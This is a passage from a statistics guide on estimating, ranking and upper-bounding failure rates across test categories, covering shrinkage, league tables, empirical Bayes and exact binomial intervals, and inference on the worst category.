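E[w(p) · p | data] / E[w(p) | data]

With w(p) = p and a beta prior, this amounts to adding one imaginary failed trial to every category. J's estimate becomes 3.5/56, or 6.3%. Pericchi and Pérez point out that changing the weights this way is equivalent to changing the prior. A tester who cares more about bad categories can therefore reach the same estimate as one who expects bad categories to be more common.

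Changing the loss function only partly makes up for a prior that nearly rules out bad categories. For the category with a true failure rate of 20%, four failures in 20 trials give an estimate of 7.9% under squared error. LINEX loss with c = 50 raises the estimate to 11.9%, slightly below the 12.9% that the mixture prior gives under squared error.

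## How can categories be ranked, and how far can a ranking be trusted?

A tester with limited time has to decide which category to investigate first. In the running example, with a prior mean of 3% and a strength of 50, the shrunken estimates for F and H tie at 5.0%, so they don't settle the choice.

F and H tie with a posterior mean of 5%, but H's rate is more uncertain. F had three failures in 40 trials, giving a Beta(4.5, 85.5) posterior, while H had two failures in 20, giving Beta(3.5, 66.5). The chance that the true rate is above 10% is 3.1% for F and 4.7% for H, so a tester who mainly worries about rates above 10% should rank H ahead of F.

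### Five ways to rank

A simple way to compare ranking methods is to draw one possible true rate for each of the ten categories from its posterior, rank the draws, and repeat this many times. A category's expected rank is its average rank across the repetitions, with 1 for the highest failure rate. Its probability of being the worst is the share of repetitions in which it ranks first. The table gives these results for six of the ten categories.

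| Category | Direct estimate | Posterior mean | Expected rank | Chance of a rate above 5% | Chance of a rate above 10% | Chance of being the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 7.5% | 5.0% | 3.1 | 44% | 3.1% | 27% |
| H | 10.0% | 5.0% | 3.3 | 43% | 4.7% | 28% |
| J | 20.0% | 4.5% | 4.0 | 36% | 4.7% | 23% |
| D | 4.0% | 3.7% | 4.4 | 18% | 0.1% | 8% |
| B | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.3 | 5% | under 0.1% | 2% |
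| I | 0% | 2.5% | 6.7 | 11% | 0.6% | 5% |

Each column answers a different question:

- The direct estimate gives the category that failed most often in this test.
- The posterior mean gives the category where a new trial is most likely to fail. If users ask about all categories equally often, fixing this one prevents the most failures on average.
- The expected rank suits a tester who needs all ten categories in order. It depends only on which rate is higher, so a gap of 0.1 points counts as much as a gap of ten.
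- The chance of exceeding a threshold suits a developer with a fixed limit, such as a rule against release if any category fails more than 10% of the time.
- The chance of being the worst suits a tester who can investigate only one category and wants to find the worst.

F ranks first by expected rank and by the 5% threshold, but H is the most likely to be the worst. J has the highest direct estimate and ranks first at the 10% threshold, ahead of H by less than a tenth of a point. Category I has a lower posterior mean than B but is more than twice as likely to be the worst, because a high rate is much more plausible after I's ten passes than after B's 200 trials.

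These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. H is the most likely to be the worst category, but with a probability of only 28%. The table is also based on a single fixed prior, and the order of F, H and J changes with the prior strength.

### How category size affects the extremes

The four smallest categories in the running example (G, H, I and J) take the top two and bottom two places when all categories are ranked by direct estimate. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) explains why this is common and why shrinkage doesn't fix it.

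One simulation of kidney cancer rates in US counties used true rates that had no relation to population. The average county had 80,000 people. The 10% of counties with the highest observed rates had an average population of 16,000, because chance produces extreme rates most easily in small samples. The 10% with the highest posterior means had an average population of 190,000, because shrinkage moves small counties so close to the overall mean that few of them can reach the top.

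The same happens with test categories. Suppose a category's true failure rate is 8%. With 400 trials, its posterior mean will nearly always be at least 5%. With five trials, its posterior mean reaches 5% only if at least two trials fail, which happens about 5% of the time. A list of the highest shrunken estimates can therefore omit a small category because it had too few trials.

Ranking by the chance of exceeding a threshold doesn't remove the effect of size either. In a second example, using home radon measurements, Gelman and Price found that the effect nearly disappeared when the threshold was 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. They advise against choosing that threshold just because it nearly removes the effect, since the right value would change with every dataset and has no scientific meaning.

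Gelman and Price's solution is to show several maps, each made from one set of posterior draws. If the model is correct, a county's chance of appearing among the highest on any one map doesn't depend on its sample size. A county with no data would be highlighted on about a tenth of the maps. Gelman and Price think most audiences would find this confusing, and they know of no satisfactory map for general use. A tester could still look at several simulated rankings before deciding what to investigate. If J is near the top in some and near the bottom in others, J needs more trials.

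### Why shrunken estimates are too close together

Posterior means also give a misleading picture of how much the categories differ. The variance of the true rates has two parts:

variance of true rates = variance of posterior means + average posterior variance

The posterior means contain only the first part, so they vary less than the true rates. In the beta-binomial model, the variance of the posterior means for categories with n trials is n/(n + strength) times the variance of the true rates. With a prior mean of 3% and a strength of 50, the true rates have a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. For categories with five trials, the standard deviation is only 0.7 points for the posterior means but 7.9 points for the direct estimates.

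Counting the categories with posterior means above a limit can underestimate how many have true rates above it. In the running example, none of the ten categories has a posterior mean above 5%, but adding up their probabilities of having a true rate above 5% gives an expected count of 1.7.

Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, propose a single set of estimates that should serve three purposes: ranking the categories, showing the distribution of their true rates, and estimating each rate. The method has three steps:

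1. Average the posterior distributions of all the categories. This gives an estimate of how the true rates are distributed.
2. Put the categories in order of expected rank.
3. Divide the averaged distribution into as many equal parts as there are categories, and give each category the middle value of the part that matches its place.

In the running example, this produces estimates from 0.7% for G to 7.5% for F, whereas the posterior means range only from 2.0% to 5.0%. H no longer ties with F and gets 5.3%, because its expected rank is slightly lower.

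The wider spread makes estimates for individual categories somewhat less accurate. Category A's direct and shrunken estimates are both close to 2%, but the triple-goal method gives it 1.3% because A ranks ninth and the method assigns it the ninth value. Testers who want the best estimate for category A should keep the posterior mean.

*A note on the evaluation of triple-goal estimates in linear mixed models*, by Ghidey, Lesaffre and Verbeke, applies the method to another common family of multilevel models. The software documented in Lockwood's *triple_goal* returns these estimates alongside the posterior means, so a tester can compare the two.

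### Choosing a group of categories

Testers often want a list of the worst categories, not a complete ranking. In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2021) treat choosing this list as one joint decision about all the categories. The analyst limits both the share of categories to select, such as the worst 10%, and the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of the selected categories that don't belong in that group.

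The analyst ranks candidates by posterior tail probability, the chance that a candidate's true value is beyond the cut-off for the group, then selects from the top of the list and stops when the next selection would break either limit. The expected share of mistakes among the selected candidates is one minus their average tail probability.

Suppose a tester wants to list the categories in the running example whose true rates are above 5%, and accepts a false discovery rate of 20%. F is the strongest candidate, but there is a 56% chance that its true rate is 5% or lower, so the tester can't list any category.

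If every candidate has equally precise data, ranking by tail probability (the chance that the true value exceeds a cut-off) gives the same order as ranking by posterior mean. If precision varies, the choice of cut-off can change the ranking a great deal. Gu and Koenker give an example in which 85% of the true values are −1, 10% are 0.5 and 5% are 5, and the noise varies between candidates. The aim is to find the top 5% with a false discovery rate of 10%. Ranking by the chance of being in the top 5% finds 69% of them, compared with 39% for ranking by the chance of exceeding zero. The cut-off of zero favours candidates with precise, slightly positive results, even when that precision almost rules out a true value of 5.

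#### A prior without a fixed shape

These probabilities depend on the prior, especially its tails. Gu and Koenker search all possible distributions for the prior that makes the observed data most probable, rather than assuming a normal or beta shape. The result is always a discrete distribution with a limited number of values, and the data determine how many. Gu and Koenker then smooth this distribution slightly.

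In their simulations, this approach found more of the true extremes than ordinary linear shrinkage when the true values had heavy tails, but linear shrinkage did about as well when they were close to normal. The gain also requires far more data than ten categories provide. One simulation used 10,000 teachers.

#### Dialysis centres

Gu and Koenker applied these methods to 3,230 US kidney dialysis centres, using the ratio of actual deaths to the number expected for each centre's patients. The official rating system gives its top grade to 22% of centres, which would be 711 here. With data from 2004 to 2006, they estimated that 43% of the centres chosen by observed death rates would not truly belong in that group. Choosing centres by linear shrinkage had the same estimated error rate. When they limited false discoveries to 20%, only 230 centres qualified.

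Better methods helped only slightly in finding the worst centres. For the worst 4%, the estimated false discovery rate was 54% when ranking by observed rates and 52% when ranking by tail probability. The grades were also unstable. Among centres with the lowest grade in one three-year period, about a third received it again in the next, and slightly more moved up to the middle grade.

Gu and Koenker warn that no ranking method can overcome very noisy data. If the true values and the noise are both normal with equal variance, about 53% of the selections for the top 10% will be wrong, even when the analyst knows the prior exactly. If the true values have five times the variance of the noise, 30% will still be wrong. Many of these mistakes are small, since the true values of the wrong selections are often just below the cut-off.

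In the beta-binomial model, the noise in a category's observed failure rate is as large as the true variation between categories when its number of trials equals the prior strength. With a prior strength of 50, six of the ten categories in the running example (E to J) have 50 or fewer trials, so a tester can expect about even odds at best for most of the ten.

### Confidence sets for ranks

The probabilities so far all rely on a prior. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that doesn't need one. It gives each category a range of ranks that should contain its true rank at least 95% of the time over repeated samples.

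The method compares one candidate with each of the others, using confidence intervals that hold for all the differences at once. If there are p candidates, with b clearly ranked above this one and c clearly ranked below it, the set of possible ranks is

b + 1, …, p − c

Their worked example ranks five US areas by how well children from poor families do as adults. Trenton comes third. One area is clearly better than Trenton and one is clearly worse, but the data can't separate Trenton from the other two, so its true rank could be 2, 3 or 4.

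Mogstad and colleagues found that the ranges were narrow for the 50 most populous US commuting zones, but much less informative when the ranking included all zones, or smaller areas such as counties and census tracts. Smaller areas have noisier estimates, and in a longer ranking, each area has more neighbours it might change places with.

In the running example, every category's range of ranks is 1 to 10. The strongest evidence of a difference is between A and F, where an exact one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07 even before correcting for the number of comparisons. The data therefore don't rule out any order of the ten categories.

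The ranges are only as reliable as the intervals for the differences, and a careless choice of interval would give a different answer here. The usual formula gives G a standard error of zero, so A's rate of 2.0% would appear to be nearly three standard errors above G's. A would then rank as clearly worse than G, even though G's rate is based on only 25 passes.

Mogstad and colleagues show that a 95% bootstrap interval for a category's rank can contain the true rank less than 95% of the time when there are more than two categories and some have nearly equal true values. This interval is made by resampling the data, ranking the categories each time and taking the middle 95% of the ranks. Their own method is available in the R package *csranks* (2024).

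### Grading into bands

Sorting ten categories into a few broad grades may be more useful than giving each one an exact rank or a range of 1 to 10. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) developed a grading method for large US employers. They had sent the employers fictitious job applications with distinctively Black or white names and measured how much each employer's response rate differed between the two groups.

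The method starts with pairs. Let π be the posterior probability that employer A discriminates more than employer B. Ranking A as worse earns λ points if it is correct and loses one point if it is wrong, while a tie scores zero. The expected score is λπ − (1 − π), so ranking A as worse is better than a tie only if

π > 1/(1 + λ)

Kline and colleagues chose λ = 0.25, which requires a probability above 80%. They then looked for the set of grades with the highest expected score over all pairs.

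The grades have to be consistent, which pairwise comparisons alone don't guarantee. The data might separate A from C but not B from either. Giving B the same grade as both would then force A and C to share a grade. The method trades off forced ties like this against a less certain ranking.

The method sorted 97 employers into four grades, which explained 47% of the variation in discrimination across employers. The expected share of pairs in the wrong order was 5.2%, which is low partly because two employers with the same grade can't be in the wrong order. The expected rank correlation between the grades and true discrimination was only 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match.

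Including each employer's industry made a large difference. Without it, the method gave three grades that explained only 19% of the variation. A tester could add predictors to a grading in the same way, as in the Fay-Herriot model.

In the running example, only about a quarter of the 45 pairs of categories reach the 80% threshold. F has a 91% probability of being worse than A, but only a 78% probability of being worse than B. None of the pairs among D, F, H and J reaches the threshold, so the data can't support an order for the four categories that a tester would most want to rank.

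### The argument over league tables

Statisticians have argued about published rankings since the 1990s, when the British government began publishing tables of school and hospital results. *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) made the best-known case against such rankings.

Their main objection was uncertainty. They examined exam results at 325 English schools and colleges, adjusting for students' earlier exam results. For about two-thirds of the pairs, they could not tell from the data which school was better. They also reanalysed death rates for 17 New York heart surgeons and found very wide intervals for most of the ranks. Shrinkage made the estimated death rates more accurate but the ranks even less certain, because it moved the estimates closer together.

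Uncertainty was not the only problem:

- Unadjusted results partly reflect the students or patients an institution receives. Some schools with high raw results had low adjusted ones, and the reverse.
- A low-ranked institution will often improve by chance alone, and officials may credit a policy for the change.
- Institutions can manipulate the data. After New York began to publish adjusted death rates, the share of heart surgery patients reported to have congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6% in two years. Reporting more illness raises the expected number of deaths and makes a surgeon's results look better.

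Goldstein and Spiegelhalter accepted rankings as a way to choose institutions for further study, but not as a final judgement on any of them. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, found that live birth rates differed substantially among 52 British fertility clinics, but the clinics' ranks were still very uncertain. A ranking can therefore be unreliable even when the categories really do differ.

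Officials from the departments that published the tables defended them in the discussion printed with the 1996 paper. Rosemary Butler of the Department of Health argued that the public has a right to know how services perform, and that complicated warnings would confuse people. She said that the tables had already improved performance and identified institutions with "some explaining to do", and that a perfect measure would never be available. John Gardner of the Department for Education and Employment said that about half of parents found the school tables useful when choosing a secondary school. Kay (1998), in *Outside football league table tells us all we need to know*, also judged league tables worthwhile despite their difficulties.

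The tables' usefulness to parents doesn't show that they were accurate, and Butler's claim about better performance had no comparison group to support it. Another speaker, Carol Fitz-Gibbon, described health clinics in Northumberland that went from among the worst to among the best for measles immunisation after a colleague privately told them how they compared. This suggests that feedback can work without publication, but it is a single case and also lacks a comparison group.

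Deely and Smith (1998), in *Quantitative Refinements for Comparisons of Institutional Performance*, tried to improve the rankings instead, proposing two new ranking criteria for decision makers using one of Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's datasets. Goldstein became more critical of the tables, and in *School League Tables* (2008) he and Leckie argued that they were unfit for helping parents choose a school and should no longer be published. The British Academy's *Measuring success* found little good evidence about the effects of league tables. It recommended prominent "health warnings" and suggested that using the tables only inside an organisation could reduce some of the harm.

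A developer's private list of categories to investigate is closer to that internal use, and ranking a category wrongly on it mostly leads to wasted testing. In the 1996 discussion, David Draper gave evidence of how well such a list might work. He used data from US hospitals, combined into units with about 69 sampled patients each, and flagged the 20% of units with the worst death rates after adjusting for how ill the patients were. A detailed review of the care placed 40% of the flagged units among the worst 20%. That is twice the rate expected from random selection, but most of the flagged units were still not among the worst.

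## What upper bound can be put on a category's failure rate, or on the worst one?

A developer deciding whether to release a system may care less about the best estimate of a category's failure rate than about how high the rate could be. An upper bound gives that limit, but its value depends heavily on the method. For Category I, which had no failures in ten trials, two standard methods give 95% upper bounds of 25.9% and about 6%.

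### Exact binomial bounds

The exact bound uses only the category's own trials. It is the true rate at which a result this good, or better, would happen just 5% of the time. For category I, this means solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%

With no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on a category's failure rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 passes in a row to bring the bound down to 1%. For a category with failures, the bound is the failure rate at which the binomial probability of at most that many failures equals 5%, which software finds numerically.

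If the trials are independent, the exact bound is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever the true rate is. This guarantee covers only one category at a time. With ten separate bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the ten categories, so each bound has at most a 0.5% chance of being too low, and there is at least a 95% chance that none of them is. The correction raises category I's bound to 41.1%.

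The table shows both exact bounds for seven of the categories. The last column gives the 95th percentile of the posterior under the earlier beta prior (mean 3%, strength 50).

| Category | Failures / trials | Exact bound | Exact bound, all ten covered at once | Bound with the beta prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 400 | 3.6% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| D | 4 / 100 | 8.9% | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| F | 3 / 40 | 18.3% | 24.8% | 9.2% |
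| G | 0 / 25 | 11.3% | 19.1% | 5.2% |
| H | 2 / 20 | 28.3% | 38.7% | 9.9% |
| I | 0 / 10 | 25.9% | 41.1% | 6.4% |
| J | 1 / 5 | 65.7% | 81.5% | 9.9% |

Repeated answers to the same prompts can make an exact bound far too low. If five prompts pass 20 times each, the formula for 100 independent trials gives a bound of 3.0%. With the effective sample size of 6.6 calculated earlier for such a test, the bound is about 36%.

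### Where category I's lower bound comes from

The two methods give nearly the same upper bound for category A, which has 400 trials, but their bounds for category I differ by a factor of four. Almost all of that difference comes from the prior. The prior alone gives category I an upper bound of 7.7%, and the ten passes lower it only to 6.4%. With a uniform prior, the same ten passes give 23.8%, close to the exact bound.

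An exact bound of 6.4% would require about 45 passes in a row. Category I has ten, and the prior supplies the equivalent of about 35 more. This is reasonable if category I is like the other categories. If it belongs to a group of rare topics with an average failure rate of 10%, a prior with that mean and the same strength gives a bound of about 15% from the same ten passes.

A report that gives 6.4% as category I's upper bound should therefore say that the figure mainly reflects an assumption about how much categories differ. Otherwise, readers could think it is the result of testing category I.

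### Coverage for each category or only on average

The two methods give 95% coverage in different senses. The exact bound holds at least 95% of the time for each category separately. The bound from the prior holds 95% of the time on average over categories drawn from that prior, and its coverage can be much lower for some of them.

Suppose a category has ten trials. The upper bound from the beta prior is 6.4% after no failures, 9.1% after one and 11.5% after two. It always covers a true rate of 5%, but it covers a true rate of 8% only when at least one trial fails, which happens 57% of the time. Coverage drops to 26% at a true rate of 10% and to below 1% at 20%. The exact bound always covers all four rates. The beta bound's low coverage at high rates barely affects its average coverage, because the prior puts only about 4% of categories above 8%.

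The same thing happens in the normal model. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, works through a case where the sampling variance equals the between-category variance. Let both be one, and let d be the distance of a category's true value from the prior mean. The weight on the direct estimate is then ½, so the shrunken estimate is on average d/2 too close to the prior mean. The 95% interval extends 1.96 × √½, or 1.39, on either side of the shrunken estimate. If e is the sampling error of the direct estimate, the shrunken estimate misses the true value by (e − d)/2, so the interval contains the true value only if

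|e − d| < 2.77

Since e has a standard normal distribution, the coverage follows directly:

| Distance of true value from prior mean, in standard deviations | Coverage of shrinkage interval | Coverage of direct interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 95% |
| 4 | 11% | 95% |

The average coverage over all categories is exactly 95%. But fewer than 5% of categories are more than two standard deviations from the mean, and they account for about a third of the misses. Hoff points out that these outlying categories are often the ones of most concern, such as counties with high radon levels.

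Small categories fare worse. Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, give the coverage for any sampling error σ and between-category standard deviation τ:

Φ(σd/τ² + 1.96 · √(1 + σ²/τ²)) − Φ(σd/τ² − 1.96 · √(1 + σ²/τ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the earlier prior mean of 2.8% and τ of 1.5 points, a true rate of 7.3% is three standard deviations above the mean. At that rate, the interval for a category with 400 trials, like A, would have 72% coverage. The interval for a category with five trials, like J, would have almost none, because it stays close to the prior mean whatever the five results are. The normal model is only a rough guide with five trials, but the beta-binomial figures for ten trials show the same pattern.

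### Correcting for an estimated prior

Even 95% average coverage requires the right prior. Plug-in intervals are usually too narrow because they ignore the error in estimating the prior, and statisticians have proposed several corrections.

Carl Morris suggested in 1983 that the interval should be wider, to resemble one from a full Bayesian model. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2021), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, give the formula for k estimates with equal sampling variance σ² that shrink toward a fixed value m. If w is the estimated weight on the direct estimate y, the variance becomes

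wσ² + 2(1 − w)² · (y − m)² / (k − 2)

The second term allows for error in the estimated weight and is largest for estimates far from m. With ten categories, σ = 1, w = ½ and an estimate three standard errors from m, it raises the variance from 0.50 to 1.06 and widens the interval by 46%.

In 1987, Nan Laird and Thomas Louis proposed a bootstrap that simulates new datasets and estimates the prior again from each one. The resulting interval includes the variation in those estimates.

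Sen, Hirose and Lahiri (2025), in *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation*, review later corrections for small-area surveys. The coverage error of David Cox's 1975 plug-in interval shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is now the number of areas. The error of two newer intervals shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(3/2), so quadrupling the number of areas divides Cox's error by about four and theirs by about eight. Sen and colleagues show that a Bayesian can also justify the newer intervals, given a suitable prior on the between-area variance. These results are for large m, so they give little assurance to a tester with ten categories.

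Hoff describes an upper bound that allows for an uncertain prior. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds the bound. Given the category's results, there is some value that the true rate has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding. This value depends on the unknown prior, so the tester calculates an upper confidence limit for it, with a 2.5% chance of being too low, and uses that limit as the bound. The true rate can exceed the bound only if it exceeds the value or the limit is too low, so the total risk is at most 5%. With ten categories, many priors fit the data, and the bound would have to be high enough to allow for all of them.

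These methods make the average coverage more reliable, but they don't guarantee 95% coverage for each category, because the estimates are still biased toward the common value.

### Robust empirical Bayes intervals

Average coverage can also fail because the prior has the wrong shape. Armstrong and colleagues show that a nominal 95% interval that assumes the true values are normally distributed can have average coverage as low as 74% if they aren't. The potential loss is greatest when shrinkage is strong. As a rule of thumb, it is less than five percentage points if the direct estimate gets at least 30% of the weight. With a prior strength of 50, that requires at least 22 trials, and H, I and J have fewer.

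Their robust interval keeps the usual shrunken estimate but widens the margin around it, in three steps:

1. Express the bias of the shrunken estimate in units of its standard error. If the bias is b and the interval extends χ standard errors each way, the chance of missing the true value is Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b).
2. Consider every distribution of biases whose average square is σ²/τ², which the data can estimate. Find the one that produces the most misses.
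3. Increase χ until even that distribution produces an average of only 5% misses.

Estimating how heavy the tails are can shorten the interval. If the true values are normal, the extra width is then at most about 11% when the direct estimate has a weight of at least 10%, but it can reach 39% with stronger shrinkage.

Armstrong and colleagues applied this to data on how growing up in each of 595 US commuting zones affects children's later income. For children from poorer families, the direct 90% intervals were about ±$643 a year on average, and the robust ones were about ±$160.

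Such large gains are possible only because the method guarantees coverage on average, not for each zone. Armstrong and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. First, anyone who reports shrunken estimates has already accepted worse results for some units in return for better results overall. Second, about 95% of the intervals in a large set will still contain their true values. Third, a result by John Pratt implies that if each interval must have 95% coverage, no method can shorten the usual interval by more than 15% on average.

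The first two arguments make sense for a report on hundreds of categories in which no single one matters much, but they are weaker when a developer has to decide whether one particular category is safe. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix, 2023) tests robust intervals in simulations that combine a clinical trial of hormone therapy with observational data and split the women into 30 subgroups. With 8,000 women in the trial, the intervals reached about 95% coverage on average and were roughly half as long as those from the trial alone. But the worst-covered subgroup's interval contained its true value only 9% to 48% of the time, depending on the version of the method.

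Robust intervals also need many categories, because the typical size of the biases has to be estimated from them. The smallest simulations by Armstrong and colleagues had 100 units. Average coverage stayed near 92% or higher when the errors were normal, but fell to 88% in the worst case when each unit had ten observations with strongly skewed errors. Counts of rare failures are also skewed, so the version that Armstrong and colleagues constructed for Poisson counts would suit them better.

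### Borrowing information while keeping coverage in every category

Pratt showed in 1963 how an interval can use prior information and still have 95% coverage for every true value. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, extended his method to many groups, using the other groups' data in place of a prior. They call this approach "frequentist, assisted by Bayes", or FAB.

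A 95% interval contains every candidate value that a test with a 5% error rate doesn't reject. The usual test splits the 5% equally, rejecting a candidate if the estimate is among the lowest 2.5% or the highest 2.5% of the results it would produce. Any other split also gives 95% coverage, and the split can differ from one candidate to the next. If w(θ) is the share of the error on the low side for candidate θ, the interval contains every θ for which

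y + σ · z(0.05 · (1 − w(θ))) < θ < y + σ · z(1 − 0.05 · w(θ))

where z(q) is the standard normal value with probability q below it. The usual interval has w = ½ everywhere. FAB instead makes w large for candidates above the value that the other groups suggest and small for those below it. An estimate near the expected value then rules out distant candidates more easily, and the interval is shorter. If the estimate is far from the expected value, the interval is longer than usual. Wrong information from the other groups can make the interval too long, but it can't reduce the coverage, as long as w doesn't depend on the group's own estimate.

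Yu and Hoff tested the method on radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties, 82 of which had the two or more homes needed to calculate an interval. The direct intervals were 30% wider on average than the FAB intervals, and FAB was narrower in 77 counties. The other five had moderate or large samples and averages some distance from the overall mean. In a simulation based on the same data, ordinary empirical Bayes intervals were about as wide as FAB on average, but their coverage ranged from about 91% to 98% across counties. Burris and Hoff found similar gains for 196 counties in four states, where FAB intervals were 23 to 26% narrower than direct ones.

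These gains exceed Pratt's 15% limit because the limit assumes a known sampling variance. In the radon data, each county's variance was estimated, sometimes from only two homes. A direct interval from two homes extends 12.7 estimated standard errors each way, while a one-sided bound extends only 6.3, so dividing the error probability better between the two sides shortens the interval much more. When Burris and Hoff simulated data with known variances, the average reduction was at most 13%.

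#### No gain for a one-sided upper bound

FAB can't improve on the ordinary one-sided 95% upper bound, y + 1.645σ, which uses no data from other groups. The upper end of the FAB interval is y + σ · z(1 − 0.05 · w), and w is always less than one, so the upper end is always above that bound. FAB shortens a two-sided interval by making it more like a one-sided one, and a tester who needs only an upper bound can already use a one-sided interval.

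Hoff (2019), in *Smaller p-values via indirect information*, found the same limit for hypothesis tests. Accurate information from other groups can at best halve a two-sided p-value, to the one-sided p-value, but wrong information can make the p-value many times larger.

The original FAB methods assume normally distributed errors, and Burris and Hoff left counts to future work. But the one-sided binomial test behind the exact bound is already the most powerful of its kind, apart from a small loss because counts are whole numbers. So if the tester wants 95% coverage whatever category I's true rate is, data from the other nine categories can't bring I's bound much below 25.9%. A much lower bound requires either more trials in I or an assumption about how I resembles the others.

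### Bounding the worst category

The tester may want to bound J's true rate or the highest true rate among the ten categories. The table compares five methods, and all except the posterior give at least 95% coverage without a prior.

| Method | What it bounds | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of the separate exact bounds | Highest true rate | Independent trials | 65.7% |
| Simultaneous exact bounds | All ten true rates at once | Independent trials | 81.5% for J, 41.1% for I |
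| Conditional bound | True rate of the category with the highest observed rate | Independent trials and a fixed selection rule | 64.8% |
| Posterior of the maximum | Highest true rate | A correct prior | About 12% or 23%, depending on the prior |
| Retesting on fresh cases | True rate of the retested category | New, independent cases from the same category | Under 5% after 59 passes |

#### Exact and simultaneous bounds

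An upper bound on the highest true rate needs no correction for having ten categories. Let v be the category with the highest true rate. Its exact upper bound is at or above its true rate at least 95% of the time, and the largest of the ten bounds can't be lower than v's. So the largest bound, 65.7%, is a valid 95% upper bound on the highest true rate. It also bounds J's true rate, which can't be higher than v's. Selecting the worst category biases its observed rate upward, which makes an upper bound safer.

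A tester needs simultaneous bounds to claim that all ten published bounds hold. The tester also needs simultaneous bounds to single out the category with the lowest bound, because a category gets the lowest bound partly through good luck. A's bound should then be 4.6% instead of 3.6%.

The drawback is that the smallest category largely determines the largest bound. Five passes in five trials give an upper bound of 45.1%, so the bound on the highest true rate would have been at least that high even if no category had any failures.

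Spreading the trials evenly across the 10 categories would help a great deal. To show with 95% confidence that no category fails more than 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 passes in a row in each, or 590 trials in total. Even a system that fails only once in 1,000 trials on average has a 45% chance of missing this target, because a single failure in the 590 trials is enough. With 93 trials per category, each category can have one failure and still meet the 5% limit. This takes 930 trials in total, fewer than the 1,000 in the running example.

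#### Inference on winners

"Inference on Winners" (Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, 2024) presents a method for estimating the true value of whichever option has the best observed result in a study. For failure rates, the "winner" is the category with the highest observed rate.

Their conditional method considers only repetitions of the test in which the same category wins. If the estimates are independent, the winner's estimate must be above the runner-up's, so the method uses only the part of the normal distribution above the runner-up's estimate. It then finds which true values are consistent with the winner's result. Berman and colleagues note that the resulting intervals have valid coverage for the specific option selected, but can become infinitely long when the leading options are close.

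For the category with the highest estimated rate, the interval widens at the lower end. Suppose that category leads the runner-up by only 0.1 standard errors. Its 95% upper bound is then about 0.4 standard errors above its estimate, lower than the usual 1.645, because such a small lead suggests that luck played a large part in its ranking first. Its 95% lower bound is about 30 standard errors below the estimate. The method therefore gives a usable upper bound for the top-ranked category, but the bound doesn't cover the runner-up, which could easily have a higher true rate.

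The same reasoning works with J's counts. The second-highest observed rate was H's 10%, so J needed at least one failure in five trials to come first, and it had exactly one. Given at least one failure, the probability of no more than one is

5p(1 − p)⁴ / (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

This equals 5% at p = 64.8%, slightly below J's ordinary bound of 65.7%. The lower bound is zero, because J had the fewest failures that could have put it first.

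*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) restates the conditional method for testing whether the leading result is real. At the 10% level, the smallest p-value must be less than a tenth of the next smallest. In the running example, if the categories shared a failure rate of 2.8%, the chance of a result at least as bad as the one observed was about 10% for F and 11% for H. F's p-value would have to be below about 1.1%, which is only slightly less strict than the Bonferroni threshold of 1%. The conditional method can outperform simultaneous inference only when some of the p-values are larger than expected by chance, for example because those categories' true rates are well below the limit.

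Andrews and colleagues also proposed a hybrid method to prevent extremely long intervals. It starts with a simultaneous interval that has a very high chance, such as 99.5%, of covering every option, and applies the conditional method only within that range. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains that the hybrid uses the conditional interval when the signal is strong and the simultaneous one otherwise. Its coverage guarantee holds on average over whichever category wins, but not separately for each possible winner. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) recommends this kind of method when the weaker guarantee is enough, because the conditional interval can then be needlessly long.

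These methods rely on approximately normal estimates, which five or ten trials can't provide. They also add little to the largest exact bound if a tester only needs an upper bound. They are more useful for judging whether the apparent worst category is really bad, because picking the category with the highest observed failure rate tends to overstate its true rate.

Robust empirical Bayes intervals need a similar correction if the tester reports them only for categories above some observed rate. Armstrong and colleagues derive a correction that restores average coverage among the selected categories. It uses Tweedie's formula, which requires estimating the density of the observed values across all categories, and ten categories are again too few for that.

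#### The posterior distribution of the maximum

The simulated draws used for the earlier rankings also give an upper bound on the highest true rate. In each repetition, the tester records the highest of the ten rates, and the bound is the 95th percentile of the recorded values. If the categories' posteriors are independent, the tester can also calculate the bound without simulation, because the probability that the highest rate is below x is the product of the ten categories' probabilities of having a rate below x.

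With the beta prior, the highest true rate among the ten categories has a median of about 7% and a 95% upper bound of about 12%. Both are above 5.0%, the highest of the ten posterior means. Using that mean to estimate the worst rate requires assuming that the tester has identified the worst category, whereas the median and upper bound are calculated on the basis that any of the ten could be the worst.

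The bound of 12% is less than a fifth of the exact bound of 65.7%, again because of the prior. Under the earlier mixture prior, in which 5% of categories come from a group with an average failure rate of 20%, the bound rises to about 23%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the 12% probability that J belongs to that group. The bound therefore depends mainly on how common the tester thinks very bad categories are.

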